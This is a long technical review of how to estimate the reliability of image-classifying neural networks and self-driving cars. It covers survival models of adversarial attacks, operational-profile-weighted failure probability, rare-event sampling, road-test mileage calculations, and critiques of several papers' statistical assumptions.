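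When observations come in groups of m and any two in a group have correlation r, the variance of their average is 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be if they were all independent. With 100 images per run and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 10.9, so a run provides as much information as about nine independent images. The correlation between recorded times is much higher than 0.1, because all the images in a run have the same recorded time.

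Clustering also weakens the test on held-out data. If the team split the results at random, nearly identical runs, such as the same network attacked at sizes 0.2 and 0.3, could end up in both the training and test sets. This could explain why concordance was 0.92 on both. Holding out whole networks, or a whole type of attack, would show whether the model can predict results for networks or attacks it wasn't fitted to.

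Meyers and colleagues argue that survival analysis needs few images because its precision comes from accurate timing, whereas proving a very low failure rate by ordinary testing could take billions of images. Accurate timing does help to compare how fast attacks run on two networks, but it gives no information about images outside the sample. If an attack fools the network on 75 of 100 images, the standard error of that share is 4.3 percentage points, however accurate the timing. More modestly, the researchers also propose using the method as a quick check after each change to a network, which it suits better than proving that a network is safe.

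### Images that never fail

In every AFT model that the team used, S(t) falls towards zero, so every image fails eventually. With a fixed perturbation limit, this is not always true, because no attack can succeed on a certified image. If 30% of images are safe in this sense, the true survival curve levels off at 30%. A better model would include this share, p:

S(t) = p + (1 − p) · S₁(t)

S₁ is the survival function for images that an attacker can fool. If some images can never be fooled, the average survival time over all images is infinite and can't serve as the denominator of the TRASH score. The team's formula avoids this by stopping at the longest time observed, but its result then depends on how long they ran the attacks.

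Slow attacks are another source of error, and they make networks look safer than they are. The team notes that none of its attacks is as fast as possible, so the true survival times are probably shorter. Faster attack code would raise the TRASH score even if the network stayed the same. A high score is therefore more informative than a low one, if the observation period was long enough.

### The missing defence

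The experiments left out adversarial training, the method behind the best network on RobustBench, because it takes so long. The finding that defences barely help therefore applies only to the four input and output methods tested. Meyers and colleagues argue that a defence with a long training time might work against the developer, since it raises the numerator of the TRASH score. They add that even a defence that stopped 99% of attacks would improve the score by only about two orders of magnitude.

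This reply depends on the score being the right measure. If adversarial training makes training take ten times as long and doubles the expected attack time, the score becomes five times worse, even when the network resists attack on most images. For a vehicle maker, the additional training cost could be trivial compared with the cost of a crash.

Elsewhere in the thesis, Meyers offers some direct evidence against retraining, but it comes from support vector machines, which are simpler classifiers than CNNs. After repeated retraining on attacked data, their average error on clean data rose from 0.02% to roughly 50%, although the version with a linear boundary between classes kept its accuracy. Finding a strong new attack still took only milliseconds.

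The data were artificial numbers, network traffic and social media records. The retraining labelled every attacked example "malicious", whereas adversarial training for images keeps the correct label. Labelling altered harmless examples as malicious could cause errors on the clean examples close to them. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how long an adversarially trained ResNet would withstand attack.

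## Failure probability weighted by the inputs expected in use

Benchmarks and survival models usually give every test image the same weight, although a classifier in service may meet some kinds of image thousands of times more often than others. The probability of misclassification per input (pmi) weights each possible input by how likely it is to occur. Since nobody can test every possible input, *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proposed a model that estimates the pmi from a limited number of tests. Dong and colleagues extended the model to images and robots.

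The model divides the input space into small regions, called cells. Let Opᵢ be the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ the share of that cell that the network mislabels. Then

pmi = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

If three cells receive 70%, 20% and 10% of the inputs, and the network mislabels 0%, 1% and 20% of the inputs in each cell respectively, the pmi is 2.2%. An unweighted average of the three failure rates would be 7%, because the rare, difficult cell would have a weight of one third instead of one tenth.

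### Four steps on a two-dimensional example

Siemens Mobility, Siemens's rail division, set a test problem small enough for the team to examine every cell. Each input is a point in the unit square, and the network must assign it to a class, such as a red or green traffic light.

The smallest distance between two known points of different classes was 0.004013, so the team first divided the square into 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells with sides of 0.004. No cell could then contain known points of both classes, and the team assumed that each cell had a single correct label. New data can break this assumption, because the smallest distance between points of different classes can shrink as the sample grows. If a cell turns out to contain both classes, the model sets that cell's failure share to 1 as a conservative choice.

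Next, they estimated how often inputs fall in each cell, using kernel density estimation. This method places a smooth bump on every observed point and adds the bumps together. For inputs with one coordinate, the estimated density at x is

Op(x) = [K((x − X₁)/h) + … + K((x − Xₙ)/h)] / (nh)

where X₁ to Xₙ are the observed points, K is the shape of the bump and h its width. The probability of a cell is roughly the density at its centre times its area, 0.000016.

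This step needs only unlabelled inputs recorded under the conditions of use. Training sets are often a poor substitute, because developers tend to collect similar numbers of examples from each class. The mix of inputs can change the pmi substantially. If a network mislabels 1% of daylight images and 10% of dusk images, its pmi is 1.45% when dusk accounts for 5% of use and 3.7% when it accounts for 30%. Dong and colleagues suggest reweighting old data, adding simulated data, or updating the estimate while the system runs.

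To find the failure share of each cell, the team ran the network on random points inside it and counted the wrong labels. Many cells contained no known point and so had no known correct label. For these, the team treated the label the network gave most often as correct.

Finally, they multiplied each cell's probability by its failure share and added the products. The resulting pmi was 0.489%, compared with an unweighted average of 0.298%. Errors clustered near the boundary between the classes, in the middle of the square, where inputs were also most common.

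### A pmi below the test error

The network's error on test points was 1.80%, almost four times the pmi. Dong and colleagues also tried two other artificial datasets, one sparse and one dense.

| Dataset | Test error | Unweighted average over cells | pmi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens problem | 1.80% | 0.298% | 0.489% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.803% | 0.829% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.474% | 0.525% |

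They interpret the pmi as a middle point between the other two figures and consider it more informative than either. But the model assumes that its data follow the operational profile. If the test points do too, the test error is already an unbiased estimate of the pmi. On 1,000 such points, a true pmi of 0.489% would produce about 5 errors, whereas a test error of 1.80% means 18. Unless the test set was very small or came from different conditions, the model's estimate is probably too low.

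The vote in empty cells could explain part of the gap. If the network mislabels 90% of an empty cell in a two-class problem, the wrong label wins the vote and the model records a failure share of 10% instead of 90%. The team rules this out by assuming that the network does better than random guessing in every cell, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption.

With ten classes, even assuming that the network beats random guessing doesn't guarantee that the correct label wins a cell's vote. If the network gives the correct label to 30% of a cell and the label "cat" to 60%, "cat" wins, and the model records a failure share of 40% instead of 70%. Sparse data leave more cells empty, and the gap between test error and pmi is widest for the sparse dataset, where the test error is almost ten times the pmi, compared with only 1.5 times for the dense dataset.

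### Sampling rare failures

Counting errors among random points works poorly when failures are rare. If the network mislabels one point in a billion, a million samples will almost certainly contain no failures. For images, Dong and colleagues therefore used a method from *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018), which adapted it from the simulation of rare events.

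The method, adaptive multilevel splitting, measures how close each input comes to failure:

s(x) = (highest score of any wrong class) − (score of the correct class)

The network mislabels x when s(x) reaches zero. The procedure approaches this point in stages:

1. Draw 10,000 random inputs from the region and calculate s for each.
2. Find the level of s that the top 10% reach, and discard the rest.
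3. Copy the survivors until there are 10,000 again. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the level.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero.

The estimated failure probability is the product of the shares kept at each stage and the share of the remaining inputs that the network mislabels. If six stages each keep 10% and the network mislabels 40% of the inputs that remain, the estimate is 0.1⁶ × 0.4, or 4 in 10 million. Plain sampling would need 2.5 million inputs on average to find one failure. The procedure would never end if the region contained no failures, so it stops and reports zero once the running product falls below a chosen threshold.

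Webb and colleagues checked the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already identified the 172 of 500 stated properties that the network could violate. Splitting found violations of all 172, typically in about three seconds each. Plain sampling took about three minutes per property, used 10 billion samples and missed the eight rarest. The two methods agreed closely where violations were common enough for both to measure. They also agreed on image classifiers, including a CNN with about two million weights, although splitting needed more random steps for images with more pixels.

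The method can reveal changes that a yes-or-no test would miss. Webb and colleagues tracked a digit classifier as it was trained to be provably robust to perturbations of up to 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Its resistance to random perturbations of up to 0.2 improved, but its resistance to those of up to 0.3 began to decline after about 20 passes through the data.

### Images in a compressed space

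Dividing the full space of images into cells is infeasible, because splitting the range of each colour value in a CIFAR-10 image into five intervals would give 5³⁰⁷² cells.

Dong and colleagues instead trained a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress each image into a few numbers and rebuild it from them. They used 8 for MNIST, the handwritten digits, and 16 for CIFAR-10. They estimated the operational profile in this smaller space, where similar pictures lie close together. They then used splitting in pixel space to measure the share of random perturbations around each rebuilt image that caused failures. The perturbation limit was 0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10, on a scale from 0 to 1.

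They could afford to test only a sample of k images. If image i has estimated frequency wᵢ, the estimate is

pmi = (w₁λ₁ + … + wₖλₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

For CIFAR-10, k was 25,000, and at 6.74 seconds per image the work would take about 47 hours if done one image at a time. The results compare an ordinarily trained network with one trained on PGD inputs:

| Network | Test error | pmi | Average smallest harmful change found |
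|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 2.35% | 0.047% | 0.198 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 2.12% | 0.018% | 0.514 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8.54% | 31.5% | 0.032 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.28% | 9.7% | 0.337 |

The last column comes from the DeepFool attack, which may miss smaller harmful changes. Adversarial training helped by both measures. On CIFAR-10 it cut the pmi by more than two-thirds, even though the error on clean test images nearly doubled. This comparison depends on how noisy the inputs are in use. A limit of 0.1 allows each colour value to change by up to 25 steps out of 255, and the ordinary network might be more reliable with a much less noisy camera.

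The figures need caution because the MNIST sample of 70,000 images matches the size of the whole dataset, and 60,000 of those images were used for training. If the CIFAR-10 sample was similar, that would help explain how the adversarially trained network could have a pmi below its test error, since it mislabels only 0.13% of its training images. A pmi for future use should be estimated from images the network has never seen.

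The weights also appear to count frequency twice. Random sampling from a dataset that follows the operational profile already picks common kinds of image more often, and the formula then gives those images extra weight. Suppose 90 of 100 images show daylight, with a failure share of 1%, and 10 show night, with a failure share of 20%. The correct pmi is 2.9%, but weighting each daylight image by 0.9 and each night image by 0.1 gives 1.2%.

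This could help explain the very low MNIST figure. The ordinary network mislabels 0.51% of its training images without added noise, but its pmi with noise is only 0.047%. Noise rarely makes digits easier to read, so the weights or the rebuilding of the images must account for much of the difference. The 2021 version of the model divided the compressed space into cells and tested the most common ones. For an MNIST network with the same training and test errors, it gave a pmi of 3.65%, about 77 times higher.

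### Underwater and ground vehicles

Dong and colleagues then applied the model to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment in a tank. The vehicle's camera must recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the cage where the vehicle docks. A mislabelled object could make the vehicle steer erratically or come too close to the equipment. The team compressed each 256-by-256-pixel image into 8 numbers and tested perturbations of up to 0.06. Adversarial training lowered the pmi, but average precision, a measure of detection quality, fell from 0.92 to 0.85 on clean test images. The team plotted the pmi but gave no exact values.

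In a second case, with a real wheeled robot that had to recognise five traffic signs, adversarial training seemed to harm reliability. Average precision fell from 0.99 to 0.80 overall, and from 0.99 to 0.52 for one-way signs. The pmi includes errors on clean images as well as errors caused by noise, so a large enough loss on clean images can outweigh any gain in robustness.

For vehicles, the team counts as an input only the first frame in which an object becomes visible. This avoids treating a series of nearly identical frames as independent demands. The resulting pmi describes first sightings, but a vehicle that misreads a sign at first may correct itself a few frames later.

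### Independence between cells

The model also provides an upper confidence bound. It adds the variances of the cells' contributions, which is valid only if their errors are independent, and takes the square root to get the standard deviation of the pmi. The 97.5% bound is

upper bound = pmi + 1.96 × standard deviation

For the Siemens problem, the team lists a variance of 0.000004 and an upper bound of 0.4899%, which don't match. A variance of 0.000004 means a standard deviation of 0.002 and an upper bound of 0.88%. For this and the other two artificial datasets, the published bound follows only if the listed variance is actually the standard deviation, so the column is probably mislabelled. The accepted manuscript of the journal version by Dong and colleagues has the same figures under the same heading.

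If 0.000004 is the standard deviation, the bound is only 0.0008 percentage points above the estimate. This precision depends heavily on the cells' errors being independent. The standard deviation of the sum of m errors with equal standard deviations is √m times that of one error if they are independent, and m times if they are perfectly correlated. With 62,500 cells, perfect correlation would make the standard deviation 250 times larger, or 0.001, and raise the upper bound to 0.69%. A correlation of only 0.01 between every pair of cells would make the standard deviation 25 times larger than it is under independence.

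Errors in the estimated failure shares are independent, because the team draws separate random points in each cell, but errors in the estimated frequencies are correlated. The bump around each observed point had a width of 0.2, or 50 cells, so one unusual cluster of data would raise the estimates for thousands of neighbouring cells together. Estimates elsewhere would fall, since the total probability must be 1, and this would offset part of the error. But failures cluster near the class boundary, where neighbouring errors would add up. Zhao and colleagues concede that independence is "hard to justify in practice" and defend it as a first approximation that other reliability models also use.

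The bound is also less reliable for images because its formula divides by k − 1, as if every sampled image contributed equally. If 100 of 1,000 images carried 90% of the weight, the sample would be only as informative as about 123 equally weighted images, and the true standard deviation would be almost three times the calculated one. The formula also ignores errors in the estimated frequencies and failure shares, which the team assumes are negligible.

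Even perfect correlation wouldn't close the gap with the Siemens test error of 1.80%. A confidence bound allows for random error but cannot correct a method that systematically gives low estimates, such as one that counts the network's own outputs as votes when deciding the correct labels.

### Uniform noise within a cell

Dong and colleagues assume that inputs within a cell are equally likely, arguing that images so close together probably differ only by noise. They would replace this uniform distribution if evidence supported another.

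Many real changes to an image affect its pixels together. A passing cloud darkens every pixel, and a dirty lens blurs neighbouring pixels into one another. Uniform noise applied independently to each pixel almost never produces either pattern. In *Efficient Computation of Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Arcaini, Bombarda and colleagues therefore test each realistic alteration separately, measuring the share of its plausible range over which the network's accuracy stays at or above 80%.

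| Alteration | Digit classifier | Breast cancer classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 100% | 43.8% |
| Zoom | 65.9% | 100% |
| Compression | 4.6% | 100% |
| Blur | 0.1% | 73.7% |
| Brightness | 0.1% | 57.3% |

The digit classifier withstands all the noise in the range but almost no blur, while the breast cancer classifier tolerates blur better than noise. A failure share measured with noise alone would therefore be a poor guide to how either network handles other changes. If a camera often produces blurred images, the engineer needs to include blur in the distribution within each cell.

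### Random noise and chosen perturbations

The uniform assumption fails when an attacker chooses the inputs. Suppose the network mislabels one point in a million in every cell. Under random noise, the pmi is then one in a million. An attacker who can find a mislabeled point in every cell succeeds every time, so the worst-case accuracy is zero. If such attackers alter one input in 1,000, the overall probability of failure is about 0.1%, a thousand times the pmi.

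Such points can be very rare but easy to find, as the arithmetic behind FGSM shows. If a classifier adds up n colour values with weights of equal size, FGSM shifts the sum by √(3n) times the standard deviation of the shift from uniform noise with the same limit. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is 96 times. If an image is so close to the boundary that an attacker needs only a tenth of the allowed change, noise would still have to produce a shift of 9.6 standard deviations, which has a probability of about 4 in 10²².

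Dong and colleagues found probabilities of this size in practice. They estimated that the ordinary network mislabelled 5.85 × 10⁻¹⁹ of the cell around one MNIST digit. Random sampling at a billion images per second would take 54 years on average to find the first failure. Splitting needed less than half a second per cell, because it moves towards failure in stages. It reports a nonzero probability only after finding an input that the network mislabels, so this cell does contain such inputs. This digit adds practically nothing to the pmi, but someone with access to the network's scores could use the same search to attack the network.

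### The case for measuring the share of failures

Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a network's label stays correct under random perturbations. Webb and colleagues give two main arguments for measuring it. First, a search for a single harmful input gives only a yes-or-no result, so it cannot distinguish a network that fails on half of a region from one that fails on a billionth of it. Second, some risk is acceptable in most applications. A network that recognises objects in front of a car will almost certainly never be perfect, but its manufacturer still has to decide whether it is safe enough to sell.

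*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) makes a similar case for training, describing probabilistic robustness as a compromise between good average performance and protection against every perturbation. Ignoring a small share of perturbations can avoid much of the loss in clean accuracy that adversarial training causes, with less computation. In theory, in some high-dimensional settings, a classifier that resists most perturbations can be as accurate on clean data as the best possible classifier, which is not generally true of one that must resist them all.

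Defenders of worst-case testing can reply that attackers don't choose perturbations at random. Webb and colleagues largely accept this, writing that the distance to the nearest harmful input may matter more than how common such inputs are when there is an effective adversary. Their method can also miss harmful inputs that occupy too small a part of the region.

The disagreement is mainly about which demands to count. If the modelled noise resembles the noise in use, the pmi estimates p_clean, the probability of failure on ordinary demands, but it gives no information about p_attacked, the probability of failure on attacked demands.

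### Training for probabilistic robustness

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether improving one kind of robustness also improves the other, using 229 networks, 13 training methods and seven image datasets. Some methods were forms of adversarial training. Others used a statistic of the loss over random perturbations, such as the average or the average of the worst few. If nine of ten random perturbations of an image each give a loss of 0.1 and the other gives 2, the average of all ten is 0.29, while the average of the worst two is 1.05.

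In most cases, adversarial training improved both worst-case and probabilistic robustness more than the methods designed for random noise, with little or no extra overhead. Training against random noise gave much less protection against attacks, but it led to higher accuracy on clean images and a smaller gap between performance on training data and on new data. The wheeled robot shows why these advantages can matter. A hybrid method combined the strengths of both approaches but took longer to train.

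Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, generate adversarial inputs and weight each in proportion to e^(−c × loss), where c is a positive constant, so that inputs with higher loss influence training less. With c = 1 and two inputs whose losses are 1 and 3, the first gets 88% of the weight and the second 12%. The paper reports that the method consistently improved probabilistic robustness, and that adding the weights to PGD training could improve it too. An attacker would prefer the high-loss inputs that the method gives less weight, so a gain against random noise may not carry over to attacks.

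They justify the method with a lower bound on probabilistic robustness. Several terms in the bound cancel, leaving a simple inequality:

probability of failure ≤ (average loss under random perturbation) / (smallest loss at any misclassified point)

With the usual cross-entropy loss, the denominator is at least ln 2, or 0.69, because a network that mislabels an image gives the correct class a probability of at most one half. An average loss of 0.01 therefore guarantees a failure probability of at most about 1.4%. To guarantee at most one failure in a million, the average loss would have to be below about 7 in 10 million, so the inequality is more useful as a training target than as evidence that failures are extremely rare.

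## Reliability estimates from autonomous-vehicle road tests

The estimates so far came from images that researchers selected or generated, but road tests supply inputs from real traffic, so engineers can count failures without first modelling the operational profile. A much-studied record comes from California, where companies have tested self-driving cars on public roads since 2014, mostly with a safety driver ready to take over. They had to report their mileage and every disengagement, meaning each time a car left self-driving mode because the technology failed or the driver thought it unsafe to continue. Disengagements are common enough to show a trend, but fatal crashes are so rare that most companies will have none, and their fatality rate must then be estimated from the miles driven without one.

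### The length of a failure-free test

A system with a pfd of p passes n independent demands with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the pfd is below p, an engineer needs a test so long that a system at p or worse would pass it at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

Showing with 95% confidence that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is no more than 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 demands without a failure (n = 29,956). *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) mentions this pfd as the target for the hardwired backup to the software-based protection system at Sizewell B. For 99% confidence, the test needs about 46,000 demands without a failure. If one failure occurs, the test must run to about 47,400 demands to support the 95% claim.

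The 95% confidence level describes the test, not the probability that the system meets the target. That probability also depends on how plausible the target was before the test.

The same formula applies to miles. In 2013, human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. To support the claim that it does at least as well, a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality, a figure popularized by a widely cited RAND Corporation study. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) release *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) reports just over 9 million test miles across all companies in the year to November 2025. At that pace, 275 million miles would take about 30 years. The pace also varies, and the DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) reports only 4.5 million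 miles for the year before.

### Frames that repeat the same evidence

A camera that records 30 frames a second collects 30,000 frames in less than 17 minutes. Neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene, so a 17-minute drive is not proof of a pfd below 1 in 10,000.

Suppose each second of video forms a group of 30 frames, and the outcomes of any two frames in a group have a correlation of 0.5. The formula for grouped observations then gives a variance factor of 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5, so the 30,000 frames carry about as much information as 1,900 independent frames. If the network fails on none of them, the engineer can claim a pfd below about 1 in 650. Supporting the original claim would take about 464,000 frames.

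At this correlation, a failure-free test is equivalent to 1,900 independent frames in the worst case, which occurs when failures are concentrated in a few groups and the network fails on about half of the frames in each. A test can then easily miss those groups. If the correlation is 0.5 only between neighbouring frames and halves with every further frame, the same test is equivalent to about 15,500 independent frames. An engineer therefore needs to know both how strongly neighbouring frames agree and how long a typical run of failures lasts.

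### Conservative Bayesian inference

The 3/p rule does not use what engineers knew before the test. Bayesian inference includes this knowledge as a prior distribution, which describes how probable each possible pfd is, and updates the distribution with the test results. But few assessors can justify a complete distribution, and when a test produces no failures, the answer depends heavily on the details they chose without justification.

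In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a belief that evidence can support, such as "I am 90% sure that the probability of failure on demand is at most 1 in 100,000". Many prior distributions are consistent with this statement, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test.

Suppose the assessor needs to show a pfd below 1 in 10,000. The least favourable prior puts the whole 90% at exactly 1 in 100,000, the worst value the belief allows, and the other 10% just above 1 in 10,000, where a bad system is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After 8,300 demands without failure:

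- A system at 1 in 100,000 had a 92.0% chance of passing.
- A system at 1 in 10,000 had a 43.6% chance of passing.
- The confidence is 0.9 × 0.920 / (0.9 × 0.920 + 0.1 × 0.436), or 95%.

The engineer needs 8,300 demands instead of 30,000. An assessor who was only 10% sure beforehand would need about 57,000.

Zhao and colleagues extended the method to tests with failures and applied it to fatal crashes. In their example, an assessor is 90% sure before any road test that the vehicle is a hundred times safer than human drivers. The assessor then needs 69 million fatality-free miles to show with 95% confidence that the vehicle is at least as safe as human drivers, compared with 275 million under the 3/p rule. An assessor who is 10% sure at the start needs 476 million.

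Most of the reduction in test miles comes from the prior belief. Going from 90% to 95% confidence raises the odds from 9:1 to 19:1, so the road test only has to roughly double them. The assessor must already have other grounds for 90% confidence in a rate of about one death in 9 billion miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that confidence on simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional methods because they use no machine learning. They concede that nobody yet knows how to support prior beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from these vehicles.

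Under the method's formula, a single death would also raise the mileage required from 69 million to about 1.56 billion, whereas the ordinary calculation would rise from 275 million to about 435 million. The increase is so large because the least favourable prior changes once a death has occurred. Under the new prior, a good vehicle would have only one death in 10¹⁵ miles, so a death is strong evidence that the vehicle is a bad one.

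### Doubts about independence

Zhao and colleagues treat each mile as an independent trial. Salako and Zhao drop this assumption with a model by Klotz that has two parameters. One is the pfd, x, and the other is λ, the probability that a system which has just failed also fails on the next demand. The chance of n successes in a row is

L = (1 − x) · [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹

If λ = x, a failure has no effect on the next demand and L is (1 − x)ⁿ, as before. If λ is larger, failures come in runs with an average length of 1/(1 − λ). For the same pfd, longer runs must start less often, so a test is more likely to miss them. The next table gives the chance that a system with a pfd of 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the target, passes 30,000 demands.

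| Probability of failing again after a failure (λ) | Average run of failures | Chance of passing all 30,000 demands |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (independent) | 1 | 9 in 100 trillion |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 in 10 million |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 74% |
| 1 | Endless | 99.9% |

At λ = 0.9, this system passes as often as a system whose outcomes are independent from one demand to the next and whose probability of failure on demand is 1 in 10,000. At λ = 1, a longer test adds no information, because a system that succeeds on the first demand succeeds on all of them.

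Salako and Zhao argue that an assessor can state how probable dependence is instead of deciding whether demands are independent. For example, the assessor might assign 5% to failures that cluster and 5% to failures that tend to alternate with successes. The method then searches for the combination of x and λ values that gives the lowest confidence consistent with these beliefs. They tried it with a target of 1 in 10,000 and three priors for the pfd. At first the confidence nearly matched the figure calculated by assuming independence, but as failure-free demands accumulated, it grew more slowly, peaked and then fell towards zero.

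A simplified example shows why a perfect record can reduce confidence. Suppose that before the test, an assessor assigns 90% probability to a good system, with independent failures and a pfd of 1 in 100,000. The other 10% is split equally between two bad systems with a pfd just above 1 in 10,000, one with independent failures and one with λ = 1. Confidence that the system meets the target rises from 90% to 93% after 20,000 demands without a failure, then drops to 87% after 100,000 and 47% after 300,000. By then, the good system should have failed about three times, while the bad system with λ = 1 would still have a perfect record. In practice, such a record could mean that the tests were too easy or that the software checking the answers missed failures.

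The decline depends on the belief that even an acceptable system will eventually fail. If the pfd might be exactly zero, a perfect record could simply mean that the system never fails, and Salako and Zhao's preliminary results for that case agree much better with the independent model. This exception would hardly help a CNN, since even the best CNNs mislabel some clean images.

Their title somewhat oversells the result. The assessor no longer has to assume independence, but must assign a probability to clustering, and any probability above zero eventually lowers the confidence. The possibility of alternating failures had no visible effect. The Klotz model also keeps λ constant, so it cannot represent failures that cluster at certain places or times, or a software update that changes the failure pattern.

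### Growth models for Waymo's disengagements

Developers update self-driving software during road tests, so the disengagement rate is unlikely to be constant. Zhao and colleagues fitted eight reliability growth models to 528 disengagements that Waymo reported over 51 months. After each disengagement, every model predicted the median number of miles to the next one.

The researchers did not assume that any of the models was accurate, so they checked each one's earlier forecasts against the actual distances between disengagements. When a well-calibrated model gives a 20% chance that the next disengagement will occur within a certain distance, it should occur within that distance 20% of the time. If it does so 40% of the time, the forecasts are too optimistic, and the analyst can correct the next one by changing the 20% chance to 40%. Goel–Okumoto gave the most optimistic forecasts, while Littlewood's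 model and Littlewood–Verrall were pessimistic. Musa–Okumoto was the best calibrated before correction. After correction, most of the models gave a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement.

If the gaps between disengagements are exponentially distributed, a median of 7,500 miles means an average of about 10,800, or 0.09 disengagements per thousand miles. The forecasts rest on less detail than the figure of 528 gaps suggests, because Waymo's data gave only monthly totals. The team placed each month's disengagements at random over that month's mileage, as in a Poisson process, and repeated this to see whether the results changed. This removed any real clustering within a month, so no later check on the gaps could have detected it.

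### Mileage and the trends of four firms

From December 2017, companies had to give the date of each disengagement. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, used the first two years of these records for the four firms that tested most. Their model is an NHPP with an adjustment for mileage:

rate for vehicle i on day t = λ₀(t) · xᵢ(t)

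Here xᵢ(t) is the distance the vehicle drove that day, in thousands of miles, and λ₀(t) is the firm's disengagements per thousand miles. If λ₀ is 0.1, a car that drives 50 miles a day should disengage about once every 200 days. Without adjusting for distance, a firm that doubled its driving would seem to have become half as reliable.

| Firm | Vehicles | Disengagements | Miles | Average per 1,000 miles | Fitted rate, start to end |
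|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 224 | 2,710,000 | 0.083 | 0.1 to 0.05 |
| Cruise | 304 | 154 | 1,279,000 | 0.120 | 0.2 to 0.05 |
| Pony AI | 23 | 43 | 191,000 | 0.225 | 10 to 0.1 |
| Zoox | 32 | 58 | 98,000 | 0.593 | 0.6 throughout |

The hundredfold improvement at Pony AI is weakly supported, because all of the company's events in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove very little. For Zoox, the best growth model reduced to a constant event rate.

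Hong and colleagues also fitted a spline, a flexible curve that can rise and fall several times. For Waymo, the three growth models had nearly equal AIC values, between 2,769.7 and 2,770.6, while the spline's was better by more than 13, at 2,756.2. This suggests that Waymo's rate moved up and down in a way that no smooth growth curve follows. The team still concluded that reliability was improving overall.

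They then tested whether some cars in a fleet were more prone to disengage than others by giving each car's rate in the model its own random multiplier, called a frailty. The estimated variance of the multipliers was close to zero for every firm. The test could easily have missed moderate differences, since Waymo's cars averaged fewer than two disengagements each.

### Overdispersion

Pan and colleagues reanalysed the same disengagements in 2026, using the files that Zheng and colleagues distribute. They added up each firm's events by month and fitted a simpler model, in which the rate per mile changes by the same percentage every month:

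expected events in month t = exp(α + βt) · miles driven in month t

In a Poisson model, the variance of a count equals its mean. Waymo averaged 9.3 disengagements a month, so its monthly counts should scatter around the fitted curve with a standard deviation of about 3.1. To check this, Pan and colleagues squared the gap between each observed and expected count, divided it by the expected count, added the results, and divided the total by the number of months minus the number of fitted parameters. The result, called the dispersion, should be close to 1 if the model holds. For Waymo it was 2.03, which means a standard deviation of about 4.4. A true Poisson series of 24 months would scatter this much only about three times in 1,000.

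Counts are overdispersed when they vary more than a Poisson model predicts, which can happen when events cluster. If every underlying problem produced two disengagements, the counts would have twice the Poisson variance, and 224 disengagements would come from only 112 separate problems. The quasi-Poisson adjustment corrects for overdispersion by multiplying the standard errors by the square root of the dispersion.

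| Firm | Dispersion | Estimated change in rate per month | Approximate 95% range after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2.03 | −2% | −5% to +1% |
| Cruise | 1.09 | −7% | −9% to −5% |
| Pony AI | 2.99 | −14% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 1.12 | +1% | −4% to +5% |

Waymo's estimated slope, β, is −0.021, with a standard error of 0.011 under the Poisson model and 0.016 after the adjustment. Under the Poisson model, the slope is 1.9 standard errors below zero, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96, and many analysts would take it as a sign of improvement. After the adjustment, it is only 1.3 standard errors below zero, well within the range of chance. With the adjusted standard error, the data are compatible with anything from a 70% fall in Waymo's rate over the two years to a 27% rise.

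The reanalysis's best estimate is still that Waymo's rate fell by almost 40%, so it does not show that Waymo failed to improve. Waymo also started from the lowest rate of the four, which left less room for progress. Pan and colleagues conclude that an honest analyst would keep monitoring rather than report progress. For Cruise and Pony AI, the improvement remains after the adjustment.

Overdispersion is compatible with the finding that cars in the same fleet hardly differed, because the frailty test checks for cars that are persistently worse than others, while the dispersion measures variation from month to month. A faulty software release or a move to harder routes could affect a whole fleet for a month, causing monthly variation without persistent differences between cars. The quasi-Poisson adjustment does not identify the cause. It also treats the months as independent, so if bad months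 tend to follow bad months, the true uncertainty is larger than the adjusted estimate.

### What a disengagement counts

A disengagement rate depends on the driver and the company's rules as well as the car. A cautious driver who takes over early raises the rate, and dangerous behaviour that the driver fails to notice is not counted. Zhao and colleagues warn that companies may work to reduce disengagements instead of danger. They add that a better system can make drivers trust it more and intervene less often when they should.

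California has since given up the measure. The California DMV announced new rules on April 28, 2026 (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included precautionary and routine takeovers. Companies must now report takeovers only when a malfunction or degradation prevents the system from driving reliably. The department also proposed collecting police notices of traffic violations, reports of driverless cars getting stuck, and data on hard braking on faster roads. It planned to include mileage in commercial service, which the old reports left out.

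The new data should reflect safety more closely, but analysts cannot combine them with the old series because a drop in reported events after the change could come entirely from the narrower definition.

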